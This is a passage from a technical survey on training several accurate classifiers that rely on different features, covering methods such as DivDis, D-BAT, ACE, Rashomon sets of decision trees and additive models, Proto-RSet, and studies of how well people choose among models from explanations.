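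In the linear example with equal scales, the method looks for two pairs of weights that are perpendicular and both give a margin of 5. Weight decay favours the smallest such weights, which are (5, 0) and (0, 5), the two classifiers that find-another-explanation misses. With the original scales, where x₂ = 2y, the smallest weights are (3, 1) and (−1, 3), which are also perpendicular, but each classifier uses both features. Developers should therefore put all features on the same scale before using the method, as the researchers advise in a later paper.

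The method can also separate rules that share features, such as two rules that depend on different weighted sums of the same two measurements. Find-another-explanation would mark both measurements after the first round, leaving none for the second rule.

One of the 2018 experiments used artificial data with eight features and four rules, each based on its own pair of features. All four rules gave the same label on every training example. Logistic regression reached 99% accuracy in training, but on new data where the rules could disagree, it matched them only 70%, 75%, 61% and 49% of the time. It had learned a mixture of the rules, as had decision trees, random forests and an ordinary neural network. Four networks trained with the penalty each learned something very close to a single rule. The researchers knew that there were four rules. They report that setting M, the number of networks,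 too high tends to lower training accuracy, so a developer who sees that drop could try fewer networks.

### Two kidney measurements

Ross, Pan and colleagues (*Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, 2019) applied the method to intensive care records, predicting in-hospital death from laboratory tests, vital signs and basic demographics. They averaged the predictions of several networks. With 1,000 training examples, the AUC was 0.711 for locally independent networks and 0.684 for networks that differed only in their random starting weights. With more than a million examples, both reached 0.750, and their tuning selected the weakest penalty they had tried. They suggest that more rules fit a small dataset, so there is more to gain from exploring them.

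The researchers also discussed the networks' gradients with two intensive care doctors. Ordinary networks tended to associate high creatinine with a slightly lower risk of death, which confused the doctors because high creatinine is a sign of kidney failure. The networks were already using blood urea nitrogen and urine output, which also indicate kidney problems. In one of the locally independent networks, high creatinine raised the predicted risk. Comparing the networks helped to reveal that these measurements carried overlapping information. The researchers did not test whether the doctors could pick the network that would do best on new patients.

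### When features are perfectly correlated

In the linear example, the two features are perfectly correlated, so every data point lies on one straight line. The classifiers (5, 0) and (0, 5) give the same output everywhere on that line, although their gradients are perpendicular. The penalty therefore measures how the classifiers respond to changes that never occur in the data. Many other pairs, such as (6, −1) and (0.71, 4.29), would satisfy it equally well, and only weight decay rules them out.

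This is useful if the correlation will break once people use the classifier, because the two classifiers will then disagree and the expert can choose between them. If the correlation is permanent, the expert has two classifiers that make the same predictions. The 2019 paper proposes comparing only the parts of the gradients that lie along directions in which the data vary. In the linear example, the data vary in only one direction, so the squared cosine is always 1 and no pair of accurate classifiers can satisfy the penalty. The proposed comparison ignores meaningless differences, but here it would also ignore the difference between the intended and the spurious feature.

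The problem is worse with images, where two networks can have perpendicular gradients although they use the same evidence. Some pixels never change in the training pictures, so a network's gradients for them can be enormous without affecting its predictions. Two networks can also rely on different pixels of the same shape. Ross and colleagues noticed this in 2018 and suggested first compressing each picture into a few numbers with another network. On simple drawings of shapes, this let them separate classifiers based on horizontal position from those based on vertical position almost perfectly. They had more trouble isolating size, because the compressed numbers mixed size with position.

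### Disagreeing on unlabelled examples

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, which compares classifiers' predictions instead of their gradients. Besides labelled training data, DivDis needs target data, which are unlabelled examples from the setting where people will use the classifier. If the target data include some landbirds at the seaside, a classifier that uses the bird and one that uses the background will disagree about those pictures, and measuring that disagreement doesn't require labels.

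DivDis trains one network with several heads, which are separate output layers that share the rest of the network. The loss is

Σ_i L_xent(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_(i≠j) L_MI(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ_i L_reg(f_i)

L_xent is the cross-entropy of head i on the labelled data, so every head learns to fit the training labels. The other two terms use only the target data. L_MI is the mutual information between the predictions of two heads,

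L_MI(f_i, f_j) = KL( p(ŷ_i, ŷ_j) ‖ p(ŷ_i) p(ŷ_j) )

Mutual information measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's. L_reg keeps the share of each label among a head's predictions close to an expected share, which prevents the head from giving every target picture the same label.

Suppose the target data contain equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, half of each against water and half against land. A bird head and a background head produce each of the four combinations of labels a quarter of the time, so their mutual information is zero. Two bird heads always agree, so their mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69. A bird head and a head that always predicts the opposite label also have mutual information of 0.69. Lee and colleagues chose mutual information for this reason, since these two heads disagree completely but use the same features.

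After training, DivDis ranks the target examples by how much the heads' predictions differ and asks a person to label the most disputed ones. It keeps the head that gets the most right. In 2017 Ross and colleagues had already suggested prioritizing examples on which their classifiers disagreed. Similarly, *REALITrees* (2026) lists all the near-optimal decision trees and uses them as a committee, choosing which examples to label next based on where the trees disagree.

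A person can also choose a head without target labels, by looking at heatmaps. Lee and colleagues joined handwritten digits to photographs of cars and trucks, so that zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. For a training picture that both heads labelled the same way, one head's heatmap highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the vehicle. Someone who knew that the vehicle was the intended feature could choose from that picture alone. In most experiments, though, the researchers used target labels to choose the head, so they did not test how well people interpret explanations.

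### Results with a few labels

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of the bird photographs in which the background matched the bird in every training picture. With two heads and 16 labels, DivDis was 82.4% accurate on the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for two independently trained networks. Choosing between such networks with the same procedure raised accuracy only to 36.0%, so most of the benefit came from training the heads to disagree. An earlier method by Teney and colleagues, which like local independence training encourages input gradients to differ, reached 33.4%.

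The selection step needs very few labels. DivDis with four labelled target examples did better than both adding 128 such examples to the training data and retraining the last layer on 128 of them. On the pictures of digits and vehicles, one label was enough to identify the better head, which was more than 75% accurate, while ordinary training did no better than guessing.

DivDis was tested on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images with no deliberately added shortcut. The task is to detect tumours at hospitals absent from the labelled data. DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, against 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also use unlabelled images. This suggests that the approach can help with ordinary differences between hospitals, though it does not show which features the two heads learned.

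### How often the classifiers should disagree

*Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduced a similar method, D-BAT, which trains separate networks one after another. Its penalty for a pair of two-label classifiers is

−log( p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) )

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first classifier gives to label 0. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two disagree, so the penalty is smallest when they disagree on every unlabelled example.

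But the intended classifier should sometimes agree with the spurious one. If a waterbird is in front of water, both should answer "waterbird". Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, varied the share of unlabelled pictures in which the two features pointed to different labels. D-BAT worked best when this share was 100%, and DivDis when it was 50%, where the two features are statistically independent. Away from these values, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Changing the strength of the penalty or adding classifiers did not make up for the loss.

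DivDis has trouble when the features rarely conflict because its loss then penalizes heads that each follow one feature perfectly. If the bird and the background indicate different labels in only 10% of the target pictures, a perfect bird head and a perfect background head have a mutual information of about 0.37. The heads can lower the loss by making some predictions that follow neither feature. If the features never conflict in the target data, no method of this type can separate them.

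*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method, ACE, which is meant to avoid this problem by making the heads disagree on only some of the unlabelled examples. The developer supplies a lower limit on how often the features conflict. With two heads, ACE finds the examples on which head 1 is most likely to answer 0 while head 2 answers 1, and trains both heads to give those answers with more confidence. It does the same for the opposite pair of answers. The number of examples it selects depends on the lower limit, and the other unlabelled examples do not enter the loss.

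On average over six datasets, ACE with a limit of 10% did best when the features conflicted in 10% of the target data. With a limit of 50%, it did best when they conflicted in at least half of the data but poorly when they conflicted less often, so the developer's guess still matters. Developers can estimate the limit by trying several values and keeping the highest that does not noticeably worsen the validation loss, but this takes many training runs, and the researchers used test results to help set the threshold for "noticeably".

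They also compared the methods on the original bird photographs, where about 5% of the training pictures break the usual pairing of bird and background. The background column shows how well the head that learned the background recognised it.

| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
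| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, limit of 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, limit of 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE's advantage over DivDis in the worst group is within the variation between runs. The advantage is clearer in the background column, so ACE's heads correspond more closely to the two features a person would name. This matters more if an expert has to understand the alternatives than if someone will use a few labels to choose between them.

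Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE on a problem much like the vault and its cameras that Samuel Marks suggested. The classifier has to recognise when sensors report a good outcome only because someone has tampered with them. On one of two tasks, ACE came within one percentage point of the best method, which looks for traces of tampering in the separate measurements. ACE does not use those measurements, so it might still work if the tampering left no such traces.

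All three methods need suitable unlabelled examples. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) object in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* that someone has to supply these examples and that training models to disagree on them takes a lot of computation.

### Classifiers that use different concepts

Disagreement on unlabelled pictures shows that two classifiers differ, but an expert still has to work out how. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, train several models whose reasons are already expressed in words. These concept bottleneck models first predict named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the label from those concepts alone.

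Their method trains M such models together, with a loss that combines the largest label error of any model, the largest concept error of any model, and a reward for differences between the models' concept predictions. Using the largest errors instead of the averages helps keep every model accurate. The models share one large pretrained network, which stays fixed, and each adds its own small set of weights. Because the backward pass processes the models one at a time, training them all takes little more memory than training one. Feng and colleagues report that their models are more diverse than those found by the baselines, at similar accuracy. An expert can then pick a model that emphasises the concepts that matter in the field, or treat a picture as doubtful if the models' predictions for it differ.

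A loss that rewards different concept predictions encourages at least one model to be wrong or less certain about some concepts. Whether a bird has a blue wing is a fact about the picture, so two models that predicted every concept correctly would make the same predictions. A model that appears to ignore wing colour may just be bad at recognising it. The loss also does not reward models for reasoning differently if they predict the same concepts but give them different weights when choosing the label.

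Other researchers combine the models instead of choosing one. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) builds an ensemble from accurate models with contrasting explanations, because different models may do well in different regions of the data. Ross and colleagues mentioned this possibility in 2017. The ensemble does not protect against a shortcut that most of its models use.

### Whether one of the classifiers is the right one

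All these methods depend on the intended classifier being among those they find. Benoit and colleagues proved that diversity alone cannot guarantee this. For example, suppose six classifiers are each right about a different pair of four unlabelled pictures and wrong about the other two, and a seventh is wrong about all four. Any two classifiers agree on at most two pictures, so the set is very diverse, yet none does better than guessing. In general, for n unlabelled examples there can be 2n − 1 classifiers that are each right about at most half of the examples, with any two agreeing on at most half.

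Real networks are less arbitrary because they tend to learn simple patterns, which is why two heads often suffice in the experiments. But this means that success depends on whether the intended feature is among the patterns a particular network learns easily. Benoit and colleagues tried DivDis and D-BAT with different network designs and types of pretraining. They always kept the most accurate classifier, so poor results could not be due to choosing the wrong one. The second-best network was 10 to 20 percentage points worse than the best, and no network was best on both of their datasets. With the second-best network, DivDis reached only 49.4% accuracy in the worst group on the bird photographs with perfectly matching backgrounds, where Lee and colleagues had reported 82.4%.

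The best network can also depend on the unlabelled data. One experiment used the same labelled data with two different sets of unlabelled pictures. With the first set, D-BAT reached 89.2% using a simple network and 56.7% using a convolutional one. With the second set, it reached 55.4% using the simple network and 77.0% using the convolutional one.

Training more classifiers did not help in these tests. With the second-best networks on the bird photographs, D-BAT's accuracy in the worst group stayed at 57.1% when the number of classifiers rose from two to five, and DivDis's stayed between 48% and 52%. DivDis got worse with as many as 64 heads.

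Adding heads helps when there are fewer heads than features in the data. Lee and colleagues built each picture from four smaller ones (a digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph), each of which was enough to predict the label in training. They measured how accurately the best head could predict the label from each part alone, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Part of the picture | Two heads | Four heads | Trained on that part's labels |
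|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| House number | 66.5% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 62.5% | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| Photograph | 51.5% | 53.4% | 68.7% |

Four heads did better than two on every part, but none of the four learned much about the photograph. If the photograph had been the intended feature, an expert would have had no good classifier to choose. The hardest feature to learn is the most likely to be missing, and it may well be the intended one, since shortcuts are often easier to learn.

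Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads can also learn to disagree because of an unrelated feature while still fitting the training labels. The selection step might not reveal this. With two heads and two possible labels, exactly one head is right about each disputed example, so one of them always gets at least half of the disputed examples right. Even if both were guessing, the higher-scoring head would average about 60% over 16 labels. A developer should therefore also label a random sample of the target data, including examples on which the heads agree, to check whether the selected head is accurate enough to use.

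## Listing near-optimal models so that an expert can search and edit them

A few networks trained to differ may all miss the rule an expert would want. For simple types of model, a computer can instead find all or nearly all of the Rashomon set, the models whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. An expert can then filter the set for models with a certain property, or edit a model and see immediately whether it is still accurate enough.

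Rudin, Zhong and colleagues argue for this approach in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024). In their experience, users are rarely satisfied with the first readable model they get, because they can see its flaws. To fix a flaw, a specialist usually has to reformulate the training problem and retrain, and the new model may have other flaws. Rudin and colleagues call this the interaction bottleneck. With the whole set of near-optimal models available, experts do not have to state all their requirements in advance, because they can search the set for a model that meets a new requirement without retraining.

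Their main example uses credit records to predict who will default on a loan. Seven types of model had accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%, but they relied on different features. Scrambling an external risk score raised the loss of a model that combines many decision trees by 18%, but raised the loss of the most accurate model by only 1%. The most accurate model relied more on the number of recent credit inquiries. A single small decision tree reached about 72%, so a readable model was only slightly less accurate on these data.

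### Sparse decision trees

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an example, such as "more than three previous crimes?", and each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which gives the label. A sparse tree has few leaves. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, score a tree t by

Obj(t) = errors(t) + γ × leaves(t)

where errors(t) is the number of training examples the tree gets wrong and γ is the number of errors that an extra leaf must save to be worth adding. The Rashomon set contains every tree up to a chosen depth whose score is at most 1 + ε times the best score.

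Checking every tree is impossible even for small problems. With k yes-or-no features and at most d questions in a row, a tree is either a single leaf or one of k first questions followed by two smaller trees, so the number of trees is

N(d, k) = 1 + k × N(d − 1, k − 1)²

with N(0, k) = 1. For 20 features and a depth of four, this gives about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees.

*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) produced the first complete list for this type of model. Its algorithm, TreeFARMS, builds trees piece by piece and discards a partial tree as soon as no completion of it could be in the set. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and γ is 10. If the best tree has five leaves and makes 300 errors, its score is 350, and a tolerance of 5% allows scores up to 367.5. A partial tree with four leaves, whose finished leaves already make 330 errors, scores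 at least 370 even if its other leaves make no errors, so the algorithm can discard it and every tree that extends it. This lower bound on the score is tighter when some examples have identical features but different labels, because any tree must get some of those wrong.

The set of near-optimal trees can be enormous, so TreeFARMS saves memory by storing each subtree once and recording which subtrees fit together. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, Xin and colleagues found about 10¹² trees within 15% of the best score when each extra leaf was penalized as much as misclassifying 0.5% of the examples. With a leaf penalty of 1% and a tolerance of 5%, there were only 1,365. The number of models an expert has to choose from therefore depends heavily on the leaf penalty and the tolerance, which have nothing to do with the subject.

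Retraining on random samples of the data is a poor substitute for this search. Xin and colleagues found that CART, a standard method that picks one question at a time without looking ahead, rarely produced a tree in the near-optimal set, no matter how often they reran it.

### Faster lists

The exact algorithms often run out of time or memory. PRAXIS, which Heile and colleagues presented in June 2026, replaces the guaranteed bound with a quick estimate. For each possible question, a fast method finishes the tree on both sides, and PRAXIS drops the question if the combined score is over the limit. If it later finds a better subtree on one side, it raises the limit for the other side and searches that side again. Every tree it returns is within the limit, but it can miss some trees that qualify, most likely those whose later questions are useful only in combination.

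The table gives running times for trees with up to five questions in a row, a leaf cost of 2% of the examples and a tolerance of 3%. SORTeD is another exact algorithm. A dash means the algorithm did not finish within 90 hours and 200 GB of memory.

| Dataset | Examples | Yes-or-no features | PRAXIS | SORTeD | TreeFARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 s | 7 s | 65 s |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 0.8 s | 11 min | 9 min |
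| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 s | 34 h | – |
| News | 39,644 | 196 | 10 min | 32 h | – |
| Madeline | 3,140 | 451 | 50 min | – | – |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | 40 min | – | – |

PRAXIS found on average at least 98% of the trees, and often all of them, on the 22 datasets where Heile and colleagues could compare its output with a complete list. No exact method finishes on the hardest datasets, so nobody can check this directly there.

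All these algorithms need yes-or-no features, so developers first have to turn a measurement such as age into a few questions, for example "over 40?" and "over 60?". If the age that matters is 52, no tree in the list can use it. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026), published two months after PRAXIS, searches over all possible thresholds. It doesn't have to test each one, because moving a threshold past one example changes the number of errors by at most one. Suppose the best tree with one threshold scores 85, where lower is better, and the limit is 75. Any tree with a threshold eight examples away must score at least 77, so the algorithm can skip that threshold. In the experiments, using only a few questions per measurement had missed many good trees and some important features.

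### Searching 1,365 trees

An expert can do little with a list of a thousand trees without a way to search it. *Exploring and Curating Sparse Decision Trees with Interactive Visualization* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents TimberTrek, a display for searching such lists. It arranges the trees in concentric rings. Each segment of the innermost ring is a possible first question, the next ring shows the questions that can follow it, and a segment's size reflects how many trees it leads to. Clicking on a segment narrows the display to those trees. The user can also filter by accuracy, depth, the smallest number of examples in a leaf, or the features used, then open several trees side by side, bookmark some and record why they chose them.

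More than half of the 1,365 COMPAS trees start with a question about previous crimes, and all of them use that feature. Filtering out the trees that use age or sex leaves 33. A user can discover this in a few clicks, but would have had no reason to expect it from a single tree. However, a tree without a question about sex may still depend on it through other features, much as the biographies still revealed gender after the obvious words were removed.

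Wang and colleagues treat large segments as a sign that a feature is important. This can mislead, because a feature that developers have split into many thresholds can appear in many almost identical trees. The display also gives each feature its own colour, so it does not suit data with many features, and it cannot handle deep trees or more than two labels. Wang and colleagues illustrated its use with two invented users but did not test it with real ones. Rudin and colleagues' claim that people can easily explore hundreds of millions of well-organised models therefore goes well beyond this evidence.

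### Editing the curves of an additive model

A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. For two labels, it has the form

log(p/(1 − p)) = w₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D)

where p is the probability of one label and each f is a curve that a person can plot and read. The pneumonia model with the asthma rule was essentially of this kind. An expert who dislikes a curve can simply redraw it, but the new model may be much less accurate.

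Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, found a way to check such edits almost instantly. They make each curve a step function, so a vector w of step heights describes the whole model. The number of possible models is infinite, so nobody can list them, but the set has a simple shape. Near the vector w* with the lowest loss, the loss is approximately

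L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. There is no first-order term because the gradient is zero at the minimum. The models with a loss below a given limit therefore approximately fill an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with an equation of the form

(w − w_c)ᵀ Q (w − w_c) ≤ 1

Zhong and colleagues start from this approximation, then adjust the centre w_c and the matrix Q to make the ellipsoid as large as possible while keeping almost all of it inside the true set. To check an edit, the computer puts the new step heights into the formula. If the result is above 1, the requested model is outside the ellipsoid, and the computer finds the closest model inside it.

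A model with two weights shows what this involves. Suppose two features are nearly equal, so mainly the sum of their weights matters, and the ellipsoid is

((w₁ + w₂ − 1)/0.1)² + ((w₁ − w₂)/2)² ≤ 1

The best model has weights (0.5, 0.5). An expert who wants to stop using the second feature might set its weight to zero, which gives (0.5, 0). The left-hand side is then about 25, so the edited model is outside the set. The closest model in the set is about (0.70, 0.20), which still uses the second feature. The set also contains (1, 0), which ignores that feature. The expert can get such a model by requiring the second weight to be zero and letting the other weight adjust.

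Zhong and colleagues used a small diabetes dataset in which the curve for blood pressure jumps at about 60. Finding a model in which the curve only falls took 0.04 seconds. They also tried two edits that removed the jump in different ways. Both edited models were outside the set of near-optimal models, and within about 0.002 seconds the computer returned the closest models in the set, which kept a small jump. Building the ellipsoid took 300 to 1,100 seconds on three other datasets. Once it is built, computing the ellipsoid for a model with fewer steps takes less than a thousandth of a second.

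The set can also help an expert decide whether to take a strange jump seriously. In intensive care data, the curve for a measurement called PFratio had a deep dip at one value. Of 10,000 models sampled from the ellipsoid, 7,012 had the dip, but some of the others jumped upwards there. Only about three patients (0.012%) fell in that range, so the curve there hardly affects the loss. A similar check might have helped with the jumps near ages 67 and 86 in the pneumonia model.

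It would not have helped as much with asthma, because the limit applies to the loss on the training data, which supported the rule. If correcting a dangerous rule raises that loss above the limit, the corrected model falls outside the set, and the closest model in the set keeps part of the rule. An expert who knows that the data are misleading has to raise the limit or override it.

### Removing stored examples from an image classifier

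*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) extended the ellipsoid method to ProtoPNets, image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples called prototypes, such as the wing of a particular bird. The network scores how closely any part of the picture resembles each prototype, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds up the results for each label. People can look at the prototypes and spot one that shows the background instead of the bird.

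The Rashomon set of the whole network is too complicated to compute. Donnelly and colleagues therefore fix the prototypes and the layers that process the picture, and vary only the final weights. Those weights form a logistic regression, so the models with nearly the lowest loss again approximately fill an ellipsoid. They also let each prototype count only towards its own label. With 200 labels and ten prototypes per label, this reduces the number of weights from 400,000 to 2,000, which makes the matrix small enough to store. They call the result Proto-RSet.

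When the user clicks on prototype j to remove it, the computer adds the condition w_j = 0, which cuts the ellipsoid with a plane. The cross-section is a smaller ellipsoid, so the user can then remove another prototype the same way. The remaining weights adjust to compensate, as in the example with two weights. In one case, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked fairly different. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, every model in the set uses that prototype, and the system tells the user that it can't be removed.

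A user can also set a minimum weight for a prototype, but the set of remaining models is then no longer an ellipsoid, so the system applies such requirements after all the removals. If no model meets every condition, the system can add new prototypes taken at random from the training pictures.

Donnelly and colleagues tested Proto-RSet on pictures of birds, cars and dogs with six network designs. Once they had trained the original network, computing the set took less than 20 minutes in each of the 18 cases. Each removal took at most a few seconds, and test accuracy held up as they removed up to 100 prototypes at random.

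### The user study

For a user study, Donnelly and colleagues added a coloured square to the training pictures of 100 of 200 bird species, using a different colour for each species. They trained a network on these pictures and chose a version that had clearly learned the squares. They judged that 27 of its 1,509 prototypes showed only a square. They then asked people recruited online to find and remove such prototypes.

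Fifty-one people completed the task. The researchers excluded 20 who had either found no more than two of the 27 or removed more than two prototypes from pictures without squares. The other 31 took 33.6 minutes on average, of which only 2.1 were computing time. The researchers then gave each person's list of removals to three other methods. ProtoPDebug retrains the network with a penalty on unwanted prototypes.

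| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 min | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| Setting the weights to zero | under 0.1 min | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Setting them to zero and retraining the last layer | 8.4 min | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 min | +0.8 ± 10.4 |

Proto-RSet was about 45 times faster than ProtoPDebug, gave much steadier results and followed instructions more reliably. After one person had found all 27 prototypes, the Proto-RSet model still had seven that mainly showed squares, none of which the person had marked. ProtoPDebug received the same instructions but left 21. Retraining the last layer was nearly as accurate as Proto-RSet, but it only discourages the use of a removed prototype, so the prototype can regain some of its weight.

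The study is less convincing as a test of whether the users corrected the classifier. The pictures used to measure accuracy had no squares, and accuracy on them did not rise. A prototype of a square probably adds little to the score of a picture without a square, so removing the prototype makes little difference on these pictures. Pictures with a square of the wrong colour would have been a better test.

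The participants also removed 80.8 prototypes on average, three times as many as the researchers had judged clearly faulty, and the number varied widely between people. Most of the extra prototypes must have come from pictures with squares, given the exclusion rule, and some may have shown part of a square. Only four people earned the bonus for correcting every error within 30 minutes. The fault was a bright square that the instructions described, so a doctor looking for an unknown fault would probably find the task harder.

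### A removal that the system refused

Donnelly and colleagues also used Proto-RSet to classify photographs of skin lesions into seven diagnoses. The network had 21 different prototypes. The researchers, who were not skin specialists, picked out ten that either did not focus on the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine of these, and accuracy on the test pictures rose from 70.4% to 71.0%.

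The system would not remove the tenth prototype because every model in the set needed it. When the researchers deleted it by hand and repeated the other removals, accuracy on these pictures fell to 57.9%, so the warning was correct about accuracy.

But the refusal does not show that the prototype was medically sound, because a strong shortcut would produce the same refusal. The researchers had marked the prototype because it seemed to rely on the wrong feature. Finding out whether it was sound or a shortcut would take a skin specialist or pictures from another clinic. In the bird study, Donnelly and colleagues accounted for this problem by allowing losses up to 20% above the minimum instead of their usual 10%, because they knew the training pictures were misleading.

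### Sampling models with different explanations

An expert may not need the whole set, since many of its models are nearly the same. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) warns that complete lists soon become too large to handle. *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2026) proposes returning a small sample of models whose explanations differ. On one artificial task and five real datasets, these samples covered at least as wide a range of explanations as exhaustive methods such as TreeFARMS, with up to about 100 times fewer models.

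Their method also works with any type of model. An earlier version, *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024), leaves one trained model unchanged and adds a layer in front of it that alters the inputs. Each setting of that layer gives a new model, and the method keeps those whose loss stays within the limit. If two models give every feature the same importance, one of them is redundant.

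This approach takes much less compute than training new models, but the sample depends on the original model. If the added layer only rescales each feature, for example, it cannot make the model use a feature that the original ignored. The sample could then lack the intended rule even though the full Rashomon set contains it.

### How the type of model limits the choice

Rudin and colleagues make their case mainly for tabular data with noisy outcomes, such as loan defaults or reoffending. They point out that the set of near-optimal models can be very small if a complicated rule determines the labels exactly. They also accept that some tasks, including analysing certain medical images, may require models that people cannot interpret. Proto-RSet applies the approach to images, but it fixes most of the network in advance. If the fixed part never learned to recognise the intended feature, adjusting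 the final weights will not add it.

Even for tabular data, "near-optimal" means close to the best model of the chosen type. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) compared several types of model, including decision trees, neural networks and support vector machines, and kept every model whose error was within 5% of the best overall. On data about breast cancer and car ratings, no sparse tree of the kind TreeFARMS lists qualified, so an expert who searched only those trees would have had only noticeably worse models to choose from.

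Sparse trees did qualify on COMPAS, but the choice of model type still affected which features seemed important. Ewald and colleagues scaled each model's importance scores so that its most important feature scored 1. Whether a defendant had no previous crimes scored close to 0 or close to 1 in most of the TreeFARMS trees, but between 0.25 and 0.6 in most models in the mixed set. Trees with few leaves tend to use a feature heavily or not at all, whereas other models can give it a moderate weight. So even when TimberTrek finds no accurate tree without a certain feature, another type of model might be accurate without it.

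## How well people choose among accurate models from explanations

Ross and colleagues' 2017 procedure ends with a domain expert inspecting several accurate classifiers and picking one, but they reported no test of this step. Other researchers have asked people to choose between models, or judge them, using explanations. People did well when one model's reasons were plainly absurd but were much less reliable when both models looked sensible.

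### When one model is plainly wrong

The most encouraging result comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one classifier on the discussion posts about atheism and Christianity that Ross and colleagues later used, and another on a cleaned version without many of the features that would not generalise. They tested both on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects.

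| Classifier | Accuracy on posts from the same source | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who relied on the ordinary test set would have chosen the worse classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people online who knew something about religion but were not machine-learning experts. Each person saw explanations of six posts, with up to six words highlighted for each classifier, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. The researchers compared LIME with a simpler method, and random posts with posts chosen so that their explanations covered as many influential words as possible. They tested each of the four combinations with 100 people. Participants were good at finding the better classifier in all four, but did best with LIME and the chosen posts, so the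 choice of examples matters.

The task was fairly easy because the bad reasons were easy to recognise. The word "posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, but people can tell without knowing theology that the word has nothing to do with atheism.

Explanations can also make people doubt a single bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier before seeing explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group answered twice without seeing explanations, so some students may have changed their minds only because the researchers asked again. Explanations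 had a weaker effect in Adebayo and colleagues' study of faulty dog classifiers.

Ribeiro and colleagues studied pairs of models with nearly equal validation accuracy, but with simulated users. They added ten artificial features that predicted the label only in the training and validation data, then trained pairs of models whose validation accuracies differed by less than 0.1% and whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%. LIME helped the simulated users find the better model. But these users recognised every artificial feature they saw, which a person facing real data could not do.

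### When both models look reasonable

People tend to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, even when they are supposed to judge only its logic. Psychologists call this belief bias. For example, if all birds are animals and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. People reject this argument more often than the same argument about cats, although both are valid.

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, suspected that belief bias had made the results of earlier studies too favourable. If one model's reasons match what people expect and the other's do not, people can choose correctly without studying the explanations closely. To test this, they used three models that look for the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. The best was an ordinary version of BERT. A smaller version had an F1 score about 20 points lower,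 but its answers were broadly sensible. They trained the third to find the last word of the question in the passage and give that as its answer.

Forty-eight online workers each saw 30 questions with the ten most important words highlighted for two of the models, and chose the model they thought would perform better. The highlights were based on plain input gradients for some workers and, for others, on integrated gradients, which combine the gradients along a path from a reference input, such as a blank one, to the real one. The table shows how often workers chose correctly, where guessing would give 0.50.

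| Models compared | Input gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Best model and last-word model | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Best model and smaller model | 0.85 | 0.52 |

With integrated gradients, people almost always chose correctly when one model was absurd but could only guess when both were sensible. In the harder comparison, about half of their comments on integrated gradients complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant, compared with about 15% for plain gradients. González and colleagues point out that integrated gradients may still describe the models more faithfully. If so, people did worse with the more faithful explanation because it looked less sensible to them.

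An ordinary accuracy test would also have revealed a 20-point gap. Models in a Rashomon set have no such gap, so even the 0.85 may be too optimistic for an expert choosing among them.

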